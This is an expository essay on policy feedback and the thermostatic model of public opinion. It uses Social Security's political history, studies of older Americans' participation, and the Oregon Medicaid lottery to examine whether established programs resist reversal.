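# Policy Feedback: How Established Programs Resist Reversal by Public Opinion

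## The public as thermostat and policy as a cause of politics

Public opinion and government policy influence each other. Political scientists describe policy's effect on opinion in two ways that appear to conflict. In the thermostatic account, people who see government doing more of something begin to ask for less of it, and elected officials who want to keep their seats scale the policy back. In the theory of policy feedback, a program changes the politics around it once it is running. Some people draw an income from it, organizations form to protect that income, and officials build careers administering it. Any later government that wants to remove the program has to overcome resistance from all of them.

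The thermostatic account grew out of opinion surveys and budget figures, and it mostly concerns reactions within a year or two. Policy feedback theory came from historical work on pensions, unemployment insurance and other parts of the welfare state, often over decades. Both can hold for the same program at once, since voters may want no further rise in pension spending and still punish a government that tries to cut it.

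### The thermostat

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, wrote the public's relative preference, R, as the gap between the amount of a policy that people want, P*, and the amount they have, P:

R = P* − P

Suppose the public wants the government to spend $100 billion on a program, and it spends $90 billion. Then R, in billions, is +10, and people tell pollsters they want more. If the legislature raises spending to $105 billion, R becomes −5 and people want less, although nobody has changed their mind about the right amount. If it had raised spending only to $95 billion, R would have fallen to +5, and the public would still have wanted more, but less strongly. This shift of preference against the direction in which policy has just moved is the thermostatic response. Some people want more of a policy than others do, and P* is the position of the median person. Wlezien did not assume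 that citizens have specific budget figures in mind.

The same identity holds for changes: ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP. R can therefore fall because policy has grown or because people now want less of it, and surveys do not distinguish the two. The American survey question that Wlezien used measures R by asking whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount. Because nobody observes P*, Wlezien had to use proxies for it: dislike of the Soviet Union for defense, and expectations about business conditions for social programs.

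Using those stand-ins, he compared changes in opinion with changes in federal appropriations from 1977 to 1991. He measured opinion as the percentage of people answering "too little" minus the percentage answering "too much." For defense, a 1 percent real increase in appropriations went with a drop of about 2.7 points in that measure, a strong estimate but one based on only fifteen annual observations. For five social programs combined (big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare), the drop was reliable but only 0.18 points. When he analyzed the five budgets separately, only welfare appropriations produced a response he could distinguish from zero. The model performed even worse for crime, foreign aid and space exploration.

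Wlezien attributes the difference to information. People can react only to changes they hear about, and the press covers the defense budget far more regularly than the budget for, say, community development. In the Niskanen Center interview *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, Wlezien and his frequent co-author Stuart Soroka argue that television and newspaper coverage gives a good signal of where national policy is heading, and that the public as a whole responds to it, not only its best-informed members. Wlezien's earlier data support this for defense, but for social spending, better educated respondents reacted more.

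In the 1995 results, people reacted to appropriations, which are decisions, and showed no separate reaction to the money the government later paid out. At least in these data, the thermostatic response depends on news of spending decisions. Much of policy feedback depends instead on people receiving payments, so the two processes need not interfere with each other even when they concern the same budget line.

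Two other findings are compatible with policy feedback. With everything else in the model held constant, the real appropriations Americans wanted grew by roughly 4 percent a year for defense and 8 percent for social programs. Wlezien thought rising incomes might explain this but did not test the idea. Growing attachment to existing programs would produce a similar drift, at least for social programs, and the two explanations cannot be separated with his data. He also found that policymakers only partly follow the public's signals. Preferences drifted in a conservative direction through the 1970s and a liberal one through the 1980s. Officials who simply did what the public asked would have closed the gap quickly, so policy can evidently differ from what the public wants for years.

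When R is negative, the public wants less spending but may still want the program. If spending is 105 and the preferred level is 100, the public wants to cut 5, and a government that abolished the program would face an R of +100. The thermostat by itself therefore protects a program from repeal as long as P* stays well above zero, so the survival of a popular program is weak evidence for policy feedback. Better evidence would be a preferred level that is higher than it would have been without the program, or a policy that stays in place after the public has come to want it gone.

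### How policies make politics

In 1935 the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics," but for decades afterwards most of his colleagues treated policy as the result of politics and seldom as a cause. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, reviewed four books that studied policy as a cause, and sorted their arguments by mechanism and by the people affected. Resource effects come from the money, services, time or incentives that a policy provides. Interpretive effects come from what people learn from a policy about government, themselves or others. Either kind may act on officials, organized groups or the mass public.

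The evidence was strongest for organized groups. After Congress first made pensions for Union veterans of the American Civil War more generous, the veterans organized to demand further improvements. Pierson uses the term "spoils" for benefits like these, which give recipients a motive to mobilize. Policies can also make it easier for groups to recruit members. In Sweden, unions administered the unemployment funds, which gave workers a practical reason to join. Union membership rose quickly in the countries that adopted this design and settled at a higher level than elsewhere. In the United States, inadequate health coverage for older people gave AARP, the main lobby for retired Americans, a way to recruit members by selling insurance.

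Opponents of a policy organize too. American regulation of the early 1970s applied to companies in many industries, and executives who had previously lobbied for their own trade began to see a common interest. They formed or revived organizations that represented business in general, including the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce.

A program leaves officials with offices, staff and skills that make some later policies easier than others. When the Depression came, Sweden could build a job-creation policy on its experience of running public works. Britain had a system for paying unemployment benefit, which was much better suited to paying more benefit than to creating jobs. Officials also learn from existing programs. The political scientist Hugh Heclo, whose work Pierson discusses, found that once social insurance existed, civil servants in Britain and Sweden turned to it whenever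 a new risk to income came up.

The lessons people draw from a program can be negative. Veterans had a reason to defend their Civil War pensions, but middle-class reformers saw the pensions as a scandal of party patronage and a reason to oppose anything similar. That judgment held back federal social spending until the 1930s.

Pierson doubted how much this kind of learning explains. Different people have drawn contradictory lessons from each of the Vietnam War and the War on Poverty. An analyst has to show that a lesson changed what someone did, and was not just an argument for what they already wanted to do.

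On the mass public the literature was thin, though Pierson suspected that the largest effects would turn up there. The resource effect he thought most promising is lock-in, a rise in the cost of leaving an arrangement as investments, habits and institutions adapt to it. He took the idea from economic history, where the standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which kept its place after better layouts had appeared because typists and manufacturers had already settled on it. The economist Brian Arthur listed four conditions that favor such outcomes:

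- set-up costs are high, so that staying with one option pays;
- people get better at using an option the more they use it;
- the value of an option depends on how many others choose it;
- people try to pick the option they expect to win, which helps it to win.

Public policies often meet several of these conditions, and pensions are the clearest case. In a pay-as-you-go system, current workers pay for current retirees. Suppose this costs a worker 10 percent of her wage, and the government proposes to replace the system with private savings accounts that need the same contribution. She must now save 10 percent for her own old age and keep paying 10 percent for people who have already retired and can no longer save for themselves. Pierson calls this the double-payment problem, and it arises whether or not she likes the existing system. The problem is small while a scheme is young and few people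 have claims on it, and it grows as the scheme matures. Pierson used this difference to explain why Margaret Thatcher's government shifted pensions toward private provision and Ronald Reagan's did not.

A policy's interpretive effects on the public depend largely on whether people notice it and connect it with government. Voters notice an income tax more than a duty included in the price of goods, and according to one account reviewed by Pierson, governments that rely on indirect taxes can therefore sustain higher overall taxation. Tax breaks also attract little notice. Legislators do not vote on them each year, so there are few occasions to challenge them.

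Pierson said that nobody knew how often, or under what circumstances, policies reshape interest groups, because scholars had mainly studied single cases in which the effect was obvious. Lock-in is even harder to study because, where it works, people stop proposing the alternative, and researchers have no conflict to observe. He proposed comparing countries, including some where the arrangement had not locked in.

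### Losses, gains and who organizes

A proposed program offers its future recipients something they have never had, and many do not know they would receive it. Once the program is running, ending it would take away something they rely on. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Far more people may therefore mobilize to defend a benefit of $200 a month than mobilized to demand it. Recipients who have retired early or taken on a higher rent because of the benefit also lose more than the $200 when it stops.

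The distribution of gains and losses matters as much as their size. If 10 million taxpayers equally share the $50 million annual cost of a program that pays 10,000 people $5,000 each, repeal would save each taxpayer $5 a year and cost each recipient $5,000. Saving $5 is hardly worth an evening at a public meeting. Taxpayers would outnumber recipients by a thousand to one in a referendum, but the recipients are likely to be the only ones who attend an ordinary legislative session.

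Even recipients are tempted to leave campaigning to others, because each gains from a successful campaign whether or not he takes part. Organizations get round this by offering something that only members receive, such as AARP's insurance or the Swedish unions' unemployment funds. Public policy or gaps in it made both offers possible. Pierson cites the economist Mancur Olson, the best-known theorist of this problem, for the view that the government created the American Farm Bureau, a powerful farmers' lobby.

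Concentrated losses do not always produce a defense, however. Drawing on the political scientist Douglas Arnold, Pierson notes that people must notice a loss and trace it to a decision before they will punish anyone for it, and that they do both more readily when they are in touch with others in the same position. Dairy farmers know one another, but people who lose a disability payment usually do not, so even a heavy loss may bring no organized response. Politicians therefore prefer benefits that arrive early, costs that arrive late, and automatic formulas that change payments without a vote anyone could hold against them. A government determined to cut programs can use the same tools.

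Concentrated interests do not always support the program. The regulation of the 1970s was at a disadvantage because its costs fell on firms, which had money, staff and an obvious grievance, while the benefits of cleaner air went to everyone.

### Directions of feedback

Policy feedback can take three forms. Self-reinforcing feedback creates support for keeping a policy but not for expanding it. Accelerating feedback creates support for expanding the policy. Self-undermining feedback creates opposition to continuing it.

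In the numerical example, spending rose from 90 to 105 and the public initially preferred 100, so R started at +10. If the preferred level does not change, R drops to −5 and the public has responded only as a thermostat. Feedback is self-reinforcing if people get used to the larger program and come to regard 105 as right. R is then 0, and they would resist a cut but not ask for an increase. If the experience makes them want 120, R rises to +15, higher than before the expansion, and the feedback is accelerating. If it disappoints them so badly that they want only 80, R falls to −25.

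In three of these four cases, R falls after the expansion. A poll showing that fewer people want more spending after spending has risen therefore neither refutes policy feedback nor shows that people have turned against the program. Only accelerating feedback clearly contradicts the thermostat model's prediction about R. Testing statistically whether established programs in particular countries weaken the thermostatic response requires data that can distinguish movements in P* from movements in P.

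Much of the literature speaks instead of "positive" and "negative" feedback, and the words change their meaning from one field to the next.

| Field | "Positive" feedback | "Negative" feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostatic opinion | More of a policy raises demand for still more | More of a policy lowers demand for more |
| Welfare-state development | A policy builds support for itself and tends to stay or grow | A policy erodes its own support |
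| Policy agendas (which issues get attention) | One change sets off others and breaks up the old arrangement | A disturbance meets resistance and the old arrangement returns |

When retirees rally and defeat a cut to their pensions, scholars of the welfare state will call the process positive feedback and scholars of policy agendas will call it negative, though they agree about what happened. The confusion does more damage when it is mistaken for a disagreement about facts, as when someone contrasts "negative" thermostatic responses with "positive" support for the welfare state and asks which dominates. The two can work together, because a public that doesn't want further increases in a generous program helps keep it at a generous level.

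### Three ways a program survives

People may come to like a program. In the identity, P* then rises to P or above it, and a government that respects public opinion has no reason to remove the program. This is the route that surveys can detect, if they include questions about the program itself as well as about whether spending should go up or down.

A program may also survive because organized defenders, known as its constituency, block its removal. The constituency consists of the people and organizations that would lose if the program were removed and can act politically to prevent it. It can be a small fraction of the electorate, and the rest of the public may be indifferent or mildly hostile. Its success depends on whether its members learn of a threat in time and have access to those who decide. This protection may be invisible until a policy threat arises, meaning that opponents gain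 the power to repeal or weaken the program.

Finally, removal may be too costly, as with the double-payment problem, or procedurally too hard. Pierson (2000) later argued more generally, in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, that some courses of action can be almost impossible to reverse once begun. An American repeal bill has to pass both chambers of Congress and either gain the president's signature or survive a veto. These hurdles predate the program and would protect it even if it had no supporters, so survival that rests on procedure alone is not evidence of policy feedback. Procedure does make a program's constituency stronger, however, because its members can stop repeal by blocking it at any one of several stages.

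Programs usually rest on more than one of these supports, and one can fail while others hold. Opinion can therefore turn against a program without changing the policy. If the preferred level in the example fell from 100 to 60 and spending remained at 105, R would be −45, and an unobstructed thermostatic response would reduce spending. But spending may stay at 105 if recipients can control a legislative committee, or if no government wants to pay the transition cost during its own term. Programs with broad approval are also sometimes ended, because those who approve of them do not notice the cut or would lose too little from it to act.

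## Social Security and the voters it organized

Social Security, the federal pension for American workers, is the usual example of a program too well defended to cut, but for its first fifteen years it had few defenders outside the offices that ran it. Congress passed the law in 1935, and workers began paying a payroll tax in January 1937, but the first monthly pensions were not due until 1942. During those five years, the program was to collect money from millions of people and pay out only lump sums when workers died. The historian Edward Berkowitz writes in *The Transformation of Social Security* that some workers found notes in their pay envelopes comparing the new tax to theft.

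### Officials without a public

In 1939 Congress moved the first pensions up to 1940 and added payments for widows and children. But Social Security still lagged behind old-age assistance, a welfare benefit for the poor that the states ran with federal help. In 1949 old-age assistance paid an average of $42 a month, compared with $25 from Social Security, and more than twice as many people received it. Social Security excluded farm workers and the self-employed, so it hardly existed in rural areas. Berkowitz describes a Texas district where welfare spending was about 36 times pension spending, and whose congressman said that the pension program "means practically nothing to us."

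Welfare had more recipients than Social Security but did not prevail over it. Social Security's administrators kept their program in contention, though they lost some important arguments. In *Reasons Why the Federal Old-Age and Survivors Insurance Contributions Should Not Be Frozen*, Altmeyer (1943), the chairman of the Social Security Board, urged senators to let the payroll tax rise on schedule from 1 percent to 2 percent each for employers and employees. Congress refused to raise it at any point in the 1940s.

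The administrators had more success with benefits. In 1947 the Senate authorized an advisory council on the program, and the council chose Robert Ball, a former Social Security official, as its staff director. His report shaped the council's recommendations, which led to the 1950 amendments. These raised the average benefit by about 77 percent and brought in many new workers. Ball had returned to the agency in 1949, and in 1952 he pointed out to a congressional committee's clerk that because the payroll tax is a percentage of wages, rising wages would pay for higher benefits without a higher tax rate. Congress raised benefits by 12.5 percent that year and by about 13 percent in 1954. *Robert M. Ball* (2008), the source of these details, is a tribute in the agency's own bulletin and is likely to be generous to him.

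In 1953 the Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, proposed giving a Social Security pension to everyone over 65 at once and abolishing old-age assistance. Many old people would have gained, but pensions would no longer have depended on past contributions. The program's executives thought this would turn Social Security into another form of welfare. As government employees they could not campaign openly, so they passed their criticisms to sympathetic staff at the American Federation of Labor, who passed them to reporters. The plan failed. The economist Paul Romer notes in *Martha Derthick and Policymaking for Social Security* that the old people who stood to benefit never organized to support it. Five years later, 35 percent of people over 65 still did not qualify for a pension.

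Romer took the story from Derthick (1979), *Policymaking for Social Security*, the standard account of the program's administrators. Derthick argued that a small group of specialists dominated policy for decades, helped by technical complexity and the modest size of each expansion. She criticized the result as a "complacent, poorly informed acceptance" of a program whose costs exceeded its revenues in the mid-1970s. In *Reflections on Policymaking for Social Security*, Derthick (2004) described her central question as how such a formidable institution had developed with so little contention.

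Officials drafted the 1950 amendments but had help passing them. In the late 1940s, unions and employers had signed contracts that promised retirement pensions funded partly by the company and partly by Social Security. A higher public benefit therefore left less for the company to pay, which gave managers a reason to support an increase. Extending coverage to the self-employed gave more members of Congress constituents with a stake in the program. Ordinary people also spoke up more than Derthick's account implies. Congressional files from the 1950s contain thousands of letters asking for coverage or higher payments, although nobody can tie a particular letter to a particular vote.

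### AARP and automatic increases

Ethel Percy Andrus, a retired school principal, founded AARP, Social Security's best-known defender, in 1958, too late to explain why the program survived the 1940s. By about 2000, half of older Americans belonged to AARP. Its growth is more plausibly a result of Social Security, at least in part, because a pension lets people stop working at a similar age with a steady income, which makes them easier to recruit and to sell insurance to.

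AARP counts the 1972 law that ties benefits to consumer prices among its victories. The agency, in its tribute to Ball, credits him with helping to shape the same law. Both are interested parties, and neither is a good judge of its own influence. The first automatic increase, of 8 percent, came in 1975. From then on, benefits kept up with prices unless Congress voted to stop them, whereas in the 1940s they had lost value whenever Congress failed to act.

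Legislators can still hide a cut in the benefit formula. In 2012 Barack Obama and members of Congress considered adjusting benefits by a price index that rises more slowly. Few pensioners would have noticed the difference in any one year. AARP told them they would lose $112 billion over ten years and campaigned against the change, which did not become law. An organization with a staff of analysts can show its members that such a loss comes from a policy decision.

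### Campbell's study of older Americans

The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security mobilized the older people who depend on it most. AARP's growth alone does not show this, because its members are better educated and more affluent than other older people. In the 1950s, when benefits were small and reached only a fraction of retirees, older people took less part in politics than younger people. By the early 1980s, they voted, gave money to campaigns and contacted officials at higher rates than any other age group. Campbell credits Social Security with much of the change. The pension gave older people income and, by letting them retire, free time. It also visibly tied their living standards to government and gave a varied group of people a common identity as recipients, which parties and lobbies could appeal to.

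Her most detailed figures are in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (Campbell 2002), which draws on three national surveys.

| Measure | Aged 65 and over | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Followed Social Security news closely, 1981 | 81% | 54% of people under 65 |
| Average family income, 1989 | just over $24,000 | almost $46,000 (ages 35–49) |
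| Free time per day, 1990 | over 12 hours | 5 hours (ages 35–49) |
| Gave money to a campaign, 1996 | 12% | 9% (ages 35–64); 3% (under 35) |

Older people were 7 percent more likely to vote in 1996 than people aged 35 to 64, and 27 percent more likely than people under 35. People with more income and education are usually more politically active, and older Americans had less of both. Campbell found that their disadvantage was smaller than it looked, because they lived in smaller households, paid less tax and had years of practice in clubs and churches.

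Her most original finding is that older people's political activity over Social Security did not simply rise with income, although richer people generally do more of everything in politics. Social Security supplied over 80 percent of income for the poorest two-fifths of older people and 18 percent for the richest fifth, so the poor had much more at stake. Campbell used a survey that asked recipients whether, in the past five years, they had complained to an official about Social Security payments, considered a candidate's position on them when voting, or made a donation partly because of them. The estimated likelihood of complaining fell steeply as income rose. Voting and donating with Social Security in mind rose with income at first and then fell, as Campbell had expected, because people vote for many reasons and donors need money to spare.

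Politicians seem to have noticed which older people cared about Social Security. In 1996 the Democratic Party contacted about 5 percent of low-income older people, 13 percent of those on moderate incomes and almost none of the richest. Among younger people, the chance of hearing from a party rose with income.

The result for complaints is suggestive but rests on few cases. The survey asked only 235 older people these questions, and the estimated probability of complaining never exceeded about 6 percent, so perhaps a dozen people complained. The downward slope for income was not statistically significant by itself. Campbell relies on a joint test of income and its square, which shows that income matters but cannot confirm that complaints fall at every step up the income scale. At any given income, people with more education were more likely to complain.

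### Threats and surges

If depending on a program makes people politically active, threats to it should make them more active. Campbell (2003) tested this in *Participatory Reactions to Policy Threats*, using repeated surveys from the 1980s, and found that older people's letter writing surged when Social Security and Medicare, the health insurance program for the same age group, were threatened. People reacted more strongly when a threat would cost them more. *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*, Campbell's later summary for general readers, gives the example of 1981, when the Reagan administration proposed cutting benefits for early retirees and soon had to back down. She describes a loop in which the program makes its recipients politically capable, they defeat threats to it, and the program keeps them capable.

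Not all of the letters were spontaneous. James Roosevelt, whose father signed the 1935 law, ran a committee that sent older people thousands of solicitations from early 1983. One arrived in an envelope marked "Urgent," according to the Los Angeles Times' *James Roosevelt on Rocky Crusade for Social Security*. Alarming letters became so common that a Senate Finance subcommittee held a hearing on what its chairman, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, called "fright mail." The surges are still evidence that older people could be mobilized over Social Security, but they reflect both the recipients' own vigilance and other people's fundraising.

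Timing also affects the figures on interest. The 81 percent comes from a question about news of "legislation to deal with changes in Social Security," which the polling firm asked in the year of Reagan's proposal. The share might have been lower in a year without such a proposal.

Campbell's data also cannot separate the effect of the pension from that of everything else that changed between the 1950s and the 1980s. Medicare began, and each generation reaching 65 had more schooling than the one before. Either change could have raised participation without Social Security. Her survey questions about the program went only to households that received it, so they offer no comparison with similar people who did not. Causation may also run the other way, because groups that are already active can win larger benefits. Campbell contrasts pensioners with welfare recipients, who take less part in politics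 than their incomes would predict, and she blames intrusive caseworkers for the difference. But people who need welfare differ from pensioners in many other ways. Her case rests on several patterns that fit one explanation. The reversed effect of income is the hardest of these to explain otherwise. Stronger proof would require giving a benefit to some people and withholding it from others like them.

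### The cost of leaving

Social Security would be expensive to replace even if its recipients were not politically active. Campbell (2012) attributes this to Pierson's double-payment problem, in which workers would have to pay for current retirees' benefits and their own retirement at the same time.

Take two generations, each of which works for one period and is retired for the next. Ann has just retired and Ben has started work. Under the existing system every worker pays $10,000 in tax and later receives a pension of $10,000 from the next generation. Ann has already paid for her parents. If the government now closes the system and lets Ben save his $10,000, it can do one of three things about Ann:

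- It can refuse to pay her, in which case she loses $10,000.
- It can make Ben pay her pension as well as saving for his own, which costs him $20,000.
- It can borrow $10,000 to pay her.

If the government borrows, Ben still has to pay the interest. Suppose that savings and government debt both earn 50 percent over a generation. Ben's account grows to $15,000, but the government taxes him $5,000 to pay the interest on the money it borrowed for Ann. He is left with $10,000, the same as under the old system, and the original debt passes to the next generation. He comes out ahead only if his account earns more than the government pays to borrow, which usually means buying shares and accepting the risk that they do badly. The example ignores growth in wages and population, which would make the old system more attractive.

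Social Security might have been easier to abandon if Congress had kept to the plan of 1935. That plan would have built up a reserve of more than $46 billion by 1980 and used the interest to help pay pensions. Republicans argued that the reserve would encourage extravagance. Congress started paying benefits sooner, then froze the tax through the 1940s, and the program came to depend on current workers' taxes to pay pensions. The planned reserve would have consisted of government bonds, so the Treasury would still have had to find the cash to redeem them. Even so, the critics of the 1930s helped create the reliance on current workers that later obstructed proposals for private accounts.

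### The private accounts plan of 2005

By the 1990s some of the conditions that had protected Social Security were weakening. Specialists no longer agreed about the program, and an official advisory council that sat from 1994 to 1996 split into three camps. One wanted partial privatization, while Ball led the group that defended the traditional program. Affluent Americans had also become less supportive, though the average citizen still favored the program. Morgan (2006) attributes this to the measures that trimmed the program's growth in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which reduced what well-off people could expect to get back for their taxes. This was self-undermining feedback, at least among the affluent, and it made them likely supporters of private accounts.

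In 2005 President George W. Bush proposed to let workers under 55 put up to 4 percentage points of the 12.4 percent payroll tax, nearly a third of it, into personal accounts in return for a smaller traditional pension later. In the example, Ben would put about $3,200 into his account and leave Ann's pension $3,200 short. The government would have to borrow to cover the gap until Ben retired and began drawing his smaller pension. The accounts by themselves would do nothing to close the program's long-term deficit, and that spring Bush also endorsed slower benefit growth for middle and high earners, so workers had to weigh definite benefit cuts against uncertain returns from the accounts.

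A transition lasting decades would also have depended on Congress keeping to the design. Arnold warns that legislators can change a reform beyond recognition, as they did when Lyndon Johnson proposed concentrating money in a few cities and they spread it over 150.

Neither chamber voted on Bush's plan. Campbell reports that older people fought it, even though Bush had promised that nothing would change for anyone aged 55 or over. Campbell also found that people in the 1980s reacted in proportion to what they personally stood to lose, so retirees should have stayed fairly calm. Perhaps they did not believe the promise, since the plan would divert taxes that paid their pensions. They may also have cared about their children's benefits, or followed organizations such as AARP, which campaigned against the plan's private accounts.

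The double-payment problem better explains why the plan was hard to sell, because every way of financing it would have left some people worse off or created a large debt. It does not show that policy feedback alone defeated the plan. Republicans held 55 Senate seats and needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and the Democrats were united against them. That barrier would have protected even a much less popular program. But House Republican leaders, who faced no filibuster, did not bring the plan to a vote either, which suggests that they feared voters' reactions as well as defeat in the Senate.

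### Larger benefits, fewer staff and an emptying fund

Organized recipients were still winning increases in 2025. That January, President Joe Biden signed the Social Security Fairness Act, which the Senate had passed by 76 votes to 20. The act repealed two rules, one dating from the 1983 amendments, that had reduced benefits for people with pensions from jobs not covered by Social Security, including many teachers, police officers and firefighters. The repeal raised benefits for a few million people, many of them in strong unions, but its cost of nearly $200 billion over ten years falls on a fund that supports everyone's benefits.

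In early 2025 the Trump administration left Social Security benefits alone but cut the agency that pays them, planning to reduce its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000. It also announced that people claiming benefits could no longer confirm their identity by telephone, which would have sent many of them to a local office. AARP and other groups protested, and within weeks the agency largely restored telephone claims. The staff cuts went ahead. A claimant who must travel to an office knows what has changed and whom to blame, but a longer wait on the telephone could have many causes besides staff cuts. Two decisions are too few to prove that recipients are best at defending what they can see, but they fit that argument.

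In June 2025 Social Security's trustees projected that the reserve for retirement benefits would run out in 2033, after which incoming taxes would cover 77 percent of scheduled payments. The law does not allow the agency to pay out more than it has, so benefits would drop by almost a quarter unless Congress acted. To prevent this cut, the program's defenders will have to pass a bill, though for most of its history they have needed only to block them. When the reserve nearly ran out in the early 1980s, the parties agreed on a mixture of tax increases and benefit cuts.

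## Tests of whether receiving benefits makes people vote

Almost every older American receives a pension, so Campbell had few similar people without pensions to compare them with. Other programs leave out many people who could have used them. In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to decide who could apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Researchers could then compare the lottery's winners with its losers, who differed from them only by chance.

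Benefits might lead people to vote more often, to favor the party in power, or to defend the program, such as by writing to officials or voting against candidates who would repeal it. Only defense of the program is direct evidence of entrenchment. For example, someone who registers to vote at a benefits office may later vote for a candidate who wants to close the office.

### Who enrolls in the first place

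Suppose a town has 1,000 uninsured adults on low incomes, and Medicaid has no effect on whether they vote. Two hundred of them deal easily with forms and deadlines. Of these, 60 percent vote and 75 percent enroll. Among the other 800, 25 percent vote and 25 percent enroll. Within each group, voters are no more likely to enroll than non-voters. The 350 people who enroll include 140 voters, or 40 percent, and the 650 who do not enroll include 180, or 28 percent. A survey would find a 12-point gap in turnout between recipients and non-recipients that Medicaid did not cause.

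A program may also appear to discourage voting when it has merely attracted people who already voted less. Illness and debt, for example, lead people to apply for help, and both can keep them from voting. Age can also distort comparisons, because older people vote more and qualify for different benefits. Researchers can adjust for age and income, but few surveys record how organized people are or how much they cared about politics before they enrolled.

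*Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics* (Larsen 2019) reviewed 65 published studies and found that most had the weakness of using data from a single point in time. On average, policies had larger effects on political participation than on general political attitudes. Some of that difference could come from selection, since the habits that help people complete a benefits application also help them vote.

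### Veterans, disabled workers and mothers on welfare

The GI Bill of 1944 paid for college and vocational training for American veterans of the Second World War. For *Soldiers to Citizens* (2005), the political scientist Suzanne Mettler surveyed veterans about half a century later. Those who had used the education benefits recalled joining more civic organizations and being more politically active after the war than those who had not. Mettler attributed this both to the schooling and to the program's treatment of veterans as people entitled to help. But veterans chose whether to study, and an ambitious, sociable man was probably more likely both to go to college and to join a club. Mettler adjusted for family background and schooling, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

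For *Lessons of Welfare* (1999), Joe Soss interviewed recipients of two programs that serve people with little money. Social Security Disability Insurance pays workers who can no longer work because of a medical condition. Aid to Families with Dependent Children paid cash to poor families, mostly single mothers, until 1996. Mothers on welfare described caseworkers who could summon them, question them and stop their payments, and many concluded that government in general would not listen to people like them. Disability recipients dealt with a more predictable agency and had more confidence that officials would respond. In national survey data, welfare recipients were less likely to vote than otherwise similar people, while disability recipients were not.

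People on disability insurance and mothers on welfare differed before they applied. People need a work record to qualify for disability insurance, and most who receive it are older than the typical mother on welfare. Soss made one comparison that partly avoids this problem. Mothers on welfare who also had a child in Head Start, a preschool program that invites parents to help run it, were more confident than other mothers on welfare that they could influence government. But they had chosen Head Start, so they may have been more confident before they joined.

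Neither study could observe recipients defending their program against repeal. *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act* (Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu, 2022) treats both the GI Bill and disability insurance as examples of policy feedback where the program was not under threat and partisan conflict was only mild.

### The Oregon lottery

Oregon had closed one of its Medicaid programs to new members, and when it found money for about 10,000 places in 2008, some 90,000 people joined the waiting list. The state held eight lottery drawings between March and September. A winner could apply for insurance, along with anyone else in the household, but had to prove that the household had an income below the poverty line and assets worth less than $2,000. The insurance was fairly comprehensive, with premiums of at most $20 a month.

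Baicker and Finkelstein (2019), in *The Impact of Medicaid Expansion on Voter Participation*, matched nearly 75,000 people on the list to Oregon's voting records, so they did not have to rely on people's own claims to have voted. Because they published their main analysis plan before looking at whether the winners had voted, they could not choose the comparison that gave the most striking result.

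In the November 2008 presidential election, turnout was 33.8 percent among lottery losers and about 0.69 percentage points higher among winners. This is the effect of winning permission to apply for Medicaid. It understates the effect of insurance on those who got it, because only about 60 percent of winners returned an application and the state rejected about half of those, mostly because the applicants' incomes were too high. A few losers also got Medicaid in other ways. Winning raised the chance of enrollment by 27.1 percentage points.

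Imagine 10,000 winners and 10,000 losers. The winners cast 69 more votes and include 2,710 more people with Medicaid. If the additional votes all came from people who enrolled because they had won, the effect of enrollment is

0.69 ÷ 0.271 ≈ 2.5 percentage points,

which is about 7 percent of the losers' turnout. The calculation applies to people whom the lottery brought into Medicaid, and need not hold for those who would have enrolled anyway or who never would.

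The estimate for enrollment also assumes that winning affected voting only by getting people enrolled, which Baicker and Finkelstein acknowledge may be false. Winners may think better of a government that has just picked their name. Federal law also requires public assistance offices to offer voter registration, so even someone whose application failed may have registered while applying. If applying accounted for the whole effect, the 69 votes would be spread over about 6,000 applicants, raising turnout among them by only about 1.2 percentage points. The estimated effect of winning does not depend on how winning affected voting, and it is arguably more useful to a legislature, which can decide who is eligible but not who will enroll.

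The overall estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to a little over 5 points. A later copy of the voting records gave an estimate of 2.1 points, or 2.2 points after adjusting for whether people had voted before the lottery. Of these estimates, only the adjusted one was statistically significant by the usual test, and it passed narrowly.

| Group | Turnout among losers | Effect of enrollment | p-value |
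|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 33.8% | +2.5 points | 0.07 |
| Men | 29.6% | +5.4 points | 0.004 |
| Women | 37.2% | +0.4 points | 0.83 |
| Counties Obama won | 34.6% | +3.6 points | 0.05 |
| Other counties | 32.4% | +0.8 points | 0.73 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if enrollment had no effect. The result for men is strong and came from a comparison that the two economists had planned. The evidence that men responded more than women is less certain, because the 5-point difference between the two estimates is only on the edge of significance. The gap between the two kinds of county is smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

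Registration rose by about 2.1 points, but the increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates were again higher for men and in counties that Obama won. Baicker and Finkelstein think most of the additional voters were probably newly registered. If so, Medicaid raised turnout more by leading a few unregistered people to register and vote than by getting already registered people to vote.

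The study found no sign that the effect lasted. In November 2010 the estimated effect on turnout was an implausible fall of 11 percentage points, or 5 points after adjustment for earlier voting, and neither was statistically significant. Oregon had begun offering people who lost the first lottery places in a new one in late 2009, which made them a poor comparison group. Even the adjusted estimate is compatible with a drop of more than 13 points or a rise of 3, so it cannot exclude another effect the size of the one in 2008. In local elections, primaries and special votes up to June 2010, the estimate was a rise of 2.4 points, which was also not significant.

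Medicaid may increase turnout only in presidential election years, when reluctant voters are most likely to vote, or its effect may wear off. The Oregon data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Medicaid across state borders

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, Obama's health insurance law, was meant to extend Medicaid to adults with incomes below 138 percent of the poverty line. In 2012 the Supreme Court let each state decide whether to expand the program. When the expansion began in January 2014, poor adults without children qualified in Kentucky but not in neighboring Tennessee.

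In *The Politics of Policy*, Clinton and Sances (2018) compared counties in 32 states that lay within 100 miles of a border between a state that expanded Medicaid and one that did not. They measured changes in registration and turnout between successive midterm elections and between successive presidential elections. They also separated counties with many low-income adults from counties with few. A close race for governor that raised turnout equally throughout an expanding state would not change the difference between its poorer and richer counties, but an effect concentrated where people had become eligible would.

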